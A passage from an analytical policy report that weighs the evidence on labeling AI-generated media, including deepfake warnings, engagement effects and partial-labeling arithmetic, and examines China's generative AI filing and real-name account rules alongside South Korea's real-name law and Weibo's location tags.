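A drop of a quarter of a standard deviation leaves most of the belief in place. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) studied this remaining belief in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to a crime or a moral transgression. Some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake.

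The confession still affected how viewers judged the person, even those who said they believed the warning. The supplement to the study's preprint, Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*, describes the clip from the first two experiments. For one minute, a fictional local politician, John Carter, sits in a bar with a glass of wine and talks quietly, apparently to someone across the table. Participants knew nothing else about Carter, so the video may have influenced them more than a video of a politician they had known for years.

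Other experiments have had similar results. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in *Communication Research* in which deepfakes lowered support for politicians and fact-checks repaired only part of the damage. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested a warning about a video in which a fake witness accuses someone of a crime. Giving viewers further reasons to distrust the witness did not make the warning work better.

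Labels seem to have even less effect on written arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message about one of four public policies, such as drug imports or pay for college athletes. Telling readers that AI had written the message did not make it less persuasive. This is less worrying than the confession result, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, while a video of a confession is evidence only if the confession took place.

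### True posts with labels and fakes without them

All the posts in the American label study were misleading, so it could not test how labels affect true posts. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the EU. Each person judged 24 posts that paired a real or AI-made image with a true or false claim. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third group saw labels with some mistakes.

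Participants tended to judge the claim by the label. They believed fewer false claims that came with labeled AI images, but also fewer true ones. They also became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabeled real photographs. Someone who deliberately puts a false caption on old footage could therefore benefit from a labeling rule.

The researchers used a measure called sensitivity to separate better judgment from greater suspicion:

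*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of true claims that a person believes, *F* is the share of false claims they believe, and *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Suppose someone believes 60 percent of the true claims and 40 percent of the false ones, and that labels on the images reduce these shares to 50 and 31 percent. Sensitivity stays at about 0.5, so the person believes fewer claims of both kinds but is no better at telling them apart.

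In two survey experiments with 11,044 people, a larger study, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, also found that labels on AI images made people less likely to believe political news posts and less willing to share them, even when the claims were true. When only some AI images had labels, the unlabeled ones seemed more authentic.

In two experiments with political images, *It Works When It Works* found that labels convinced people that AI had made a picture, whether or not it had, but did not change how true they thought it was. Seeing labeled images had almost no net effect on how people saw later unlabeled ones, apparently because the labels had two offsetting effects. They made people more suspicious of everything, but also led them to take a missing label as a sign of authenticity.

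The Debrief reports that in a study of science posts with more than 400 participants, an AI label made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible. This is the only one of these studies in which labeling false posts helped them, so it needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it.

For news organizations, viewers' suspicion that an image is AI-made may matter more than the label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image, and measured demand for the outlet's newsletter. Average demand was nearly the same for both images. But it was about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the picture was AI-made, even when it was a real photograph. Some of that gap may exist because people who already distrust the news are quicker to suspect AI. Labels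 did little to correct mistaken beliefs about whether the picture was AI-made.

### When a third of the fakes have labels

Incomplete labeling could do more harm than good if it makes the remaining fakes more believable. Suppose a platform labels one fake in three, which is roughly the rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on risky topics. If a label lowers belief in that fake by 9 points, as in the German study, the other two would each have to gain 4.5 points to cancel the benefit. More generally, the break-even gain is

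*G* = *D* × *c* / (1 − *c*)

where *D* is the drop in belief for a labeled fake and *c* is the share of fakes with labels.

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured an average gain in belief of 1.9 points for unlabeled images. Across the three fakes, belief in the labeled one falls by 9 points and belief in the two unlabeled ones rises by 1.9 points each, for a total drop of 5.2 points. The side effect therefore removes about 40 percent of the benefit. Labeling would increase total belief in fakes only if fewer than about 17 percent of them were labeled. Even at the top of the study's margin of error, a gain of 3.1 points, the threshold would be about 26 percent.

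Partial labeling may raise trust in unlabeled fakes less than in real photographs. Trust in unlabeled AI images rose 1.1 points, which could be due to chance, while trust in real photographs rose 2.4. Extra trust in real photographs is a benefit, so partial labeling may have helped these participants overall. But half of the AI images in the study had labels, and nobody knows whether the gain would be the same if only a third did.

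The total also doesn't show who benefits. People determined to deceive avoid labels, so labels could easily cover less than 17 percent of their fakes even if overall coverage is much higher.

Pawelczyk and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, in which fact-checkers' warnings on some headlines made people more likely to believe the unmarked ones. The effect disappeared when true headlines had a "verified" label. Platforms could similarly label real photographs and videos if more cameras digitally signed their recordings, as California will require from 2028.

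### Sharing and engagement

Labels have a weaker effect on sharing than on belief. In the two American experiments, labels of all kinds together lowered people's stated willingness to share a misleading post by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, and had no clear effect on commenting. Wittenberg and colleagues found that the plain "AI-generated" label did little to change engagement. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that labels warning of harm, alone or combined with a process label, are better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. People may share a picture because it is funny or supports their side, and a notice about its origin doesn't change those reasons.

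Evidence from real platforms comes mainly from ordinary posts, not from fakes. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) analyzed engagement on TikTok after the platform introduced its disclosure policy, and ran eight experiments. The TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and posts that people knew to be AI-made received 7 to 8 percent fewer likes, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Viewers felt less connected to the creator, partly because they assumed the creator had put in less effort. The penalty disappeared when the AI tool seemed to take skill to use.

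Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, found larger effects in two online experiments with 325 and 371 people. Participants looked at Instagram profiles whose pictures had labels describing them as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from the researchers' business school in Copenhagen, reports how far emotional engagement fell compared with human-created content:

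| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's personal moment | about 24 points | about 46 points |
| Informative, such as a product description | about 13 points | about 27 points |

The pattern fits the explanation from TikTok, since a label does the most harm when viewers thought they were connecting with a person. Labels may therefore do less harm to advertisements. The research company MediaScience tested four ways of labeling AI-made video ads and found no decline in any performance measure, according to TV Technology's *Study*.

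*Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025) found that labeled TikTok videos had a higher median view count than unlabeled ones. But creators choose whether to label, and those who do may be more experienced or have more followers, so this doesn't show that labels attract viewers.

### What a label costs the creator

These results help to estimate *g*, the gain from leaving off a label. The hypothetical poster described earlier lost 200 of 500 yuan by labeling a clip. If income instead fell by 7 percent, as TikTok likes did, the loss would be 35 yuan. A ban that costs the poster 5,000 yuan would then be a deterrent if the chance of getting caught were above 0.7 percent, rather than 4 percent.

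In the model by Wu and colleagues, a creator who faces no penalty discloses only if a labeled clip keeps at least 77 percent of its value. Judging by likes, a typical TikTok post would keep about 93 percent, so most creators should be willing to disclose without a penalty. But likes are not income, and a platform's algorithm could turn a small loss of likes into a larger loss of views.

A label would probably reduce the audience for a deceptive post, such as a fake flood video, by much more than the 7 percent average. The same is probably true of a post showing a fake child in distress, because its appeal is entirely emotional. The small average loss mainly suggests that it is easy to get people who post ordinary AI content for profit to comply.

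Platforms can limit the harm to creators by making labels hard to notice, but then the labels don't inform viewers. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, told Sørensen that many platforms do this deliberately. He cited Meta figures showing that only about 0.006 percent of users engaged with AI labels. In May 2026, YouTube announced more prominent labels, placing them over the picture on its short videos.

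The timing of disclosure involves a similar conflict. Seeger and colleagues found that AI-enhanced posts lost less emotional engagement if viewers learned about the AI only after seeing the post. Disclosing it afterwards would suit creators, but it would come too late to keep viewers from being frightened by a fake disaster.

### From a survey to a feed

Short experiments probably overstate the effect of labels on a real feed, because they make people more attentive. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants to identify posts with false claims, and Pawelczyk and colleagues asked after every image whether the event had happened. People scrolling for fun rarely ask themselves that question, and they may not notice the label.

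The samples also leave out some of the people most at risk. The German participants were 31 years old on average, and only four of the 877 were 65 or older. In China, the "Xiaohai" videos fooled older viewers despite being labeled.

Other differences could work in the opposite direction. The American experiments used images from 2023 or earlier, some with visible flaws. Newer fakes are more convincing without a label, so there is more false belief for a label to reduce. Months of exposure could teach people what labels mean or train them to ignore labels, and ten-minute experiments cannot show which.

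*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes two ways to get closer to real behavior. Researchers can build an imitation feed and record what people click, or they can run experiments on a live platform among users who don't know they are taking part, so that being watched doesn't change how they behave. But researchers outside the platform can only post, reply, message or buy advertisements, and they have little control over who sees a post. Only a platform could randomly hide its own labels from some users.

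Field studies so far have measured likes and views, not belief. The finding that labels reduce engagement with personal content seems fairly reliable, because it appears both on TikTok and in surveys, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. The 7 percent loss of likes and the 46-point fall in reported emotional engagement measure different things, and the 7 percent figure is the better guide to what happens on a feed.

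### Chinese users and the September 2025 start date

Labels may work differently in China, where people see them more often. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes an experiment in which Chen, Wang and Hao asked 479 people on Credamo, a Chinese survey platform, to rate a screenshot of a short product video. Half of them saw a headline stating that AI had made it. The disclosure lowered their opinion of the video's quality but raised their stated willingness to engage with it. People who considered AI capable did not rate the quality lower. The result may reflect curiosity about AI, or viewers may just not have expected a personal connection from a video that was selling something.

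A field experiment on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, could provide better evidence. Deng and Qian (2026) registered the plan as *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*. The experiment would compare human-written answers with AI answers under four conditions: no label, the minimum "AI-generated" label that the Labeling Measures require, a label mentioning human revision, and a label with references. They planned to run it in April 2026 with 1,000 users and record clicks, likes and comments. No results appear to have been published yet. The design can reliably detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations or more, so it could miss one as small as the plain label's 0.14 effect on Americans' beliefs.

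No published study appears to use the start of the Labeling Measures on 1 September 2025 as a natural experiment. *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It compares video categories with a lot of AI content to categories with little, before and after a large video platform introduced a disclosure policy. Plays and likes for AI videos generally fell after the policy began, but labeled AI videos still did better than unlabeled ones, which the researchers take as a sign that disclosure reduces distrust. They describe the findings as preliminary and plan to account for the possibility that creators who label may differ from those who don't.

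The same method could work for the Measures, but the rules took effect on every Chinese platform on the same day, so no Chinese platform can serve as a comparison. Categories with little AI content are a reasonable substitute if they would otherwise have followed the same trend. Platform data would cover only what people watched and shared. To learn whether people believed fewer fakes, researchers would have needed to survey them before September 2025, but the survey that the CAC's Yu Yonghe cites took place a month after the rules began.

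## Service registration and real-name accounts

Unlike labels, which inform viewers about a clip, registration and real-name rules give the authorities information about the people behind it. In China, a company that offers a generator to the public may have to file it with the regulators, and anyone who posts through a generator or a platform must verify their identity. No published study appears to measure how filing affects deception. Researchers have studied real-name rules through several natural experiments in China and South Korea, but none involved synthetic media.

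### How a company files a generator

China has two filing procedures, and some companies must complete both. One covers algorithms, and under the Deep Synthesis Provisions it applies to services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people and to the companies that supply their technology. Within ten working days of launch, the company submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a safety self-assessment of the algorithm and the information it proposes to publish. The regulator then has 30 working days to issue a filing number or explain what is missing. The company must display the number prominently in its app or on its website, with a link to the public entry.

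The other procedure covers generative AI services under the 2023 Interim Measures. According to the law firm Han Kun, these services need a safety assessment, and providers must document where their training data came from. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies ask the model at least 1,000 test questions and need acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. A company whose app only calls a model that someone else has filed can instead register with its local CAC office, which is simpler. The maker of the flood app described earlier would probably register this way if the app ran on another company's video model.

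Both procedures examine the company and its product but not its customers. They may also not be very selective. Senchen Zhisuan, an agency that prepares filings, advertises a 98 percent success rate over more than 200 clients. The agency has a reason to inflate that figure, but if it is roughly right, the review mostly checks whether the paperwork is complete.

### How many services are on the register

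The table shows how the generative AI register has grown. The latest totals come from the CAC's (国家网信办) notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier totals come from Bird & Bird and from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). MLex's figures for new entries in 2025 also give the totals for the end of 2024.

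| Date | Generative AI services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2025, the CAC added 73 filings and local offices added 35 registrations. In the same two months of 2026, they added 133 and 224. Registrations are growing faster because many new products are built on existing models. The register now includes a large foreign company, Apple. *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (张, 2026) reports that Apple Intelligence was one of seven on-phone services whose filing the CAC announced in July 2026. The CAC lists deep synthesis algorithms separately, and that list reached its nineteenth batch on 30 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*.

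Nobody publishes the number of services that should be on the register, so its coverage is unknown. The first phase of the CAC's 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, a figure that the law firm Merits & Tree also reports without a breakdown. That is over six times the 2,200 entries in the table's last row, so most of these products cannot have been on the register. However, many were probably small chatbots or apps that did not have to file, and others may have broken different rules.

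### Unfiled services and app stores

Under the 2021 algorithm rules, a company that fails to file can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, the same maximum as for a platform that transmits unlabeled content. Regulators can also order it to stop accepting new users until it has dealt with a security risk. The 2026 campaign targeted unfiled models, but its total is not broken down by violation, so it does not show how many services the CAC closed for failing to file.

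App stores are probably a more effective control than fines. Because they must check filings for every app that applies, a company without a filing cannot get its app listed and loses most of its potential customers. Such a company is therefore much more likely to be stopped than a user who posts an unlabeled clip. In August 2023, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store. But this control does not cover websites, or models that people download and run themselves.

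### What filing adds when the deceiver is a user

The person who makes a fake flood video does not appear on any register. The filing identifies only the company that runs the app, so investigators need that company's logs to find the user. Filing is useful mainly because it ensures that the regulator can reach a company with duties toward its users. Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires the company to screen prompts and outputs, keep logs, report illegal content to the authorities, and warn, restrict or ban the users responsible.

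In the earlier example, punishment depended on four steps that each succeeded half the time, so the risk was about 6 percent. Registration and identity checks mostly help with one of those steps, connecting a clip to a person. If they made that step certain, the risk would double to 12.5 percent, still far below the 30 percent threshold that Tyler cites.

Screening prompts may prevent more deception than tracing users, because a provider can refuse to generate a video before anyone is deceived. But screening will miss many cases, because a prompt for a flooded main street could come from a filmmaker, and the false claim is in the caption, which the provider never sees.

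Filing also does not cover every generator. Han Kun notes that the Interim Measures do not apply to those who develop or use a model internally without offering it to the public in China. Someone who runs an open model on a home computer therefore has no provider to verify their identity or keep a log.

### Identity checks in China

In China, anyone who posts a clip on a platform is subject to its identity check, however the clip was made. A decision of the national legislature in December 2012 required services that publish users' posts to verify who the users are. Rules on usernames in 2015 adopted the principle "real names backstage", under which the platform knows who a user is but other users see only a nickname. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, forbids platforms to serve users who refuse the check, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions extended the duty to AI tools in 2023.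 Since July 2025, people have also been able to verify themselves through a state-run digital identity, which spares them from giving their ID number to each platform. It is voluntary, but *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) warns that China may soon require every internet user to have one.

Two other measures made part of this identity public. On 28 April 2022 Weibo, China's largest microblogging site, began to show every user's location, by province within China and by country abroad. Users could not turn this off. Other platforms soon did the same. According to China Digital Times, Weibo said in its notice that it aimed to reduce impersonation and malicious disinformation, and a student sued the company over privacy.

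In October 2023, WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and other large platforms announced that self-media accounts with more than 500,000 followers would have to show their operators' real names if they covered subjects such as current affairs or finance. The rule gives well-known commentators more to lose from a false post, but hoaxes often start on small or new accounts, which it does not cover. No study appears to have measured the rule's effect on false information.

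### The lent account

A verified account identifies its registered holder, who may not be the person who posted. In a case the Beijing Internet Court publicized in November 2026, a user surnamed Zhang had lent an account to someone else. Pornographic posts meant to lure people to another service then appeared on the account, and the platform muted it permanently. Zhang sued to have the ban lifted, arguing that someone else had posted the content.

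The court dismissed the claim, according to China National Radio. It held that a person who registers and verifies an account is responsible for its security, and that someone who voluntarily lends an account should foresee the risk. The case did not involve AI, but the same reasoning would apply to an account that published a synthetic video.

The ruling should make accounts more expensive to rent. If an owner values an account at 1,000 yuan and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a renter will get it banned, the owner should ask for at least 300 yuan. If owners could recover their accounts by blaming the renter, they might accept almost nothing. However, 300 yuan is not much to a poster who gains 200 yuan from each unlabeled clip, since two clips would cover it, and it is trivial to a fraudster expecting 20,000 yuan.

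China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud also prohibits people from illegally selling, renting or lending phone cards, payment accounts and internet accounts. Investigators who find the holder of a rented account may be able to trace the payment to the renter, so the identity check is still useful, though finding the renter this way takes longer.

### South Korea's real-name rule, 2007 to 2012

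South Korea's identity-check rules are the best-known test of whether people behave better when they can be identified. The country first required the checks on election-related websites, because politicians worried about what people wrote there during campaigns. In July 2007 the government extended them to all websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors, and in 2009 to those with more than 100,000, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. Users had to prove their identity with their resident registration number, but most sites still let them post under a nickname.

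In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim compared two discussion forums, one run by a large portal where people used nicknames and the other by a newspaper that already displayed real names. They searched the posts for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions and compared the months around the law with the same months of 2006.

| Share of posts with swear words | 60 days before | 60 days after |
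|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Nickname forum, same period of 2006 | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Swearing fell by 1.5 percentage points on the nickname forum, whereas it had risen by 0.7 points over the same period a year earlier. Swearing did not change on the newspaper's forum, where people were already using their names. This is what one would expect if the law had worked.

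Two other results make the law look less effective. Over six months, the share of posts with swear words on the nickname forum fell further, from 5.6 to 3.3 percent, but the number of such posts rose by about a third, from 1,025 to 1,351 a month. Total posts had more than doubled by then, in the run-up to a presidential election.

The people who had been swearing did not clearly stop, either. Cho and Kim identified 199 users who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the law, and 32 percent of them swore again in the month after it. In 2006, with no new law, the figure for a similar group was 30 percent. The improvement may have come largely from changes in who was posting and how much, rather than from individual users becoming more careful.

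The government's own assessment was less favorable. Poynter (2012) reports that a study by the communications regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9 percent. The two studies measured different things on different sites, so they do not contradict each other, but neither found the large improvement lawmakers had hoped for.

In the first three weeks, daily posts on the nickname forum fell by 16 percent, from 462 to 388, while the number of people posting hardly changed. Over six months, both went up. But total activity is a poor measure of lost speech, because a busy forum can still lose the few people who had the most reason to stay anonymous.

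### The data breach and the Constitutional Court

The rule also led large companies to hold identity data that hackers wanted. In July 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld in South Korea, which had about 50 million people. Stolen identity numbers are worse than stolen passwords because their owners cannot easily change them.

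South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the real-name rule on 23 August 2012. It found that the rule infringed the freedom of speech of both users and site operators, and users' right to control their personal information, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012) adds that the judges regarded the rule as a prior restraint on speech and found that it had done little to curb the defamation it was meant to prevent. The court also observed that users had moved to foreign websites, which the rule did not reach. In 2009, YouTube had turned off uploads and comments for accounts set to South Korea to avoid verifying users, who could get around this by choosing a different country.

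The decision covered only privately run sites. In 2021 the court also struck down identity checks on news sites during election campaigns, treating them as a restriction on anonymous speech, according to an English summary by ElectionJudgments. But in December 2022 it upheld identity checks on public bodies' message boards by five votes to four, according to Asia Business Daily. South Korea therefore enforces its ban on election deepfakes without a general real-name rule.

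### Location tags on Weibo

The Weibo change of April 2022 makes a cleaner experiment than the Korean law, because the company announced it only 16 minutes before it took effect and users had no time to adjust. Yang and Xu happened to be recording the comments on 165 large government and media accounts every five minutes when the change came, so their data include comments that censors later deleted (*User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, 2025). For about 12 hours, a glitch also showed locations on older comments, so they could see where people had been posting from before the change.

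Officials had presented location tags as a way to curb misinformation and foreign interference, but Yang and Xu found no decline in comments from abroad. On posts about international affairs, these comments briefly rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post and then returned to their earlier level. The tag carried no penalty, and few of these users seem to have minded others seeing which country they were in.

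The users who withdrew were in China. On posts that mentioned a particular province, comments from users in other provinces fell from 6.10 to 0.42 per post, and a smaller share of the remaining comments were critical. Replies insulting people for their home region rose sharply. Yang and Xu conclude that users feared attacks from other users more than punishment by the state, because fear of the state should have most strongly silenced people commenting on their own province.

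That inference is weaker than it looks because comments from within the province fell by 92 percent, from 1.85 to 0.15 per post, compared with 93 percent for outsiders. The difference is that locals resumed commenting sooner. The data also end on 9 May, 11 days after the change, and cover only the most visible comments, so they show the initial effect better than any lasting one.

Other studies also found mixed effects on comments. Yu and Margolin (2024), in *Topic territoriality and the cost of civility*, found that language on Weibo became more civil overall, but confrontations between locals and outsiders became more toxic. Li, Xu and Guo (2026), in *Location, Location, Reaction*, argue that location tags can suppress or provoke negative comments, depending on the type of account. They analyzed more than 160,000 comments and found that people became less likely to post criticism under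 government-run accounts, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Professor Xu examines the effects of mandatory IP disclosure on online criticism*.

### From abuse to synthetic misinformation

Findings about swearing and political comments apply poorly to synthetic media. People who swear know they are doing it and can make the same point without the insult. Someone who carelessly shares a fake flood video believes it is real, so being identifiable gives them no reason to hesitate. Someone determined to deceive has no milder version to post, because the purpose of the post is to deceive.

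Readers can easily recognize an insulting comment and report it, and the platform then needs only the author's identity to act. Convincing fakes are much harder to spot, and identity checks don't help detect them.

Two studies of China's real-name checks concern behavior closer to deception. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two large investment forums that introduced the checks at different times. Information quality improved on the forum that had adopted them, relative to the other. The gains came from very active users who stayed and became more prudent. These users resemble the profit-seeking posters who depend on an established account.

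Li and Hui found less encouraging results when they examined more than 1.9 million posts on three Chinese forums around June 2017 to see whether identity checks reduced piracy. Piracy fell only very briefly and increased in the long run. The effect of the drunk-driving crackdown that Tyler describes also wore off. Piracy is deliberate and often profitable, so it may be a better guide to commercial fakes than swearing is.

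China's recent experience supports the same conclusion. Its real-name checks were in force for years before AI video became common, but they did not prevent the fake disasters and cloned celebrities in the published cases. The people who posted these fakes either did not expect to be identified or did not think it would matter. Still, there might have been more fakes without the checks, which presumably helped the police find some of the people they punished.

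### Foreign tools, privacy and lawful speech

Foreign generators fall outside China's filing requirement, but a person who uses one and posts the clip on Douyin still needs a verified account there. Real-name accounts therefore cover more routes to a Chinese audience than registration does. But they do not identify the author of a clip that was first posted on a foreign platform and then reposted in China by thousands of verified users.

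Real-name registration reduces everyone's privacy, including that of the great majority who never post a fake. South Korea's breach shows the danger of having every large website collect identity numbers. China's digital identity system reduces that danger by giving platforms a code instead of the number, similar to the "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed. But the Chinese state runs the system and can connect the codes to people, which would make government surveillance easier.

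How much real-name registration discourages lawful speech depends on what the authorities do with the information. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for what they called false statements about a SARS-like illness, which turned out to be the start of the COVID-19 epidemic. A resident with real footage of a flood that local officials want to play down has reason to fear similar treatment. The resident usually posts from a personal account that can be traced to them, while an organized deceiver can rent someone else's account.
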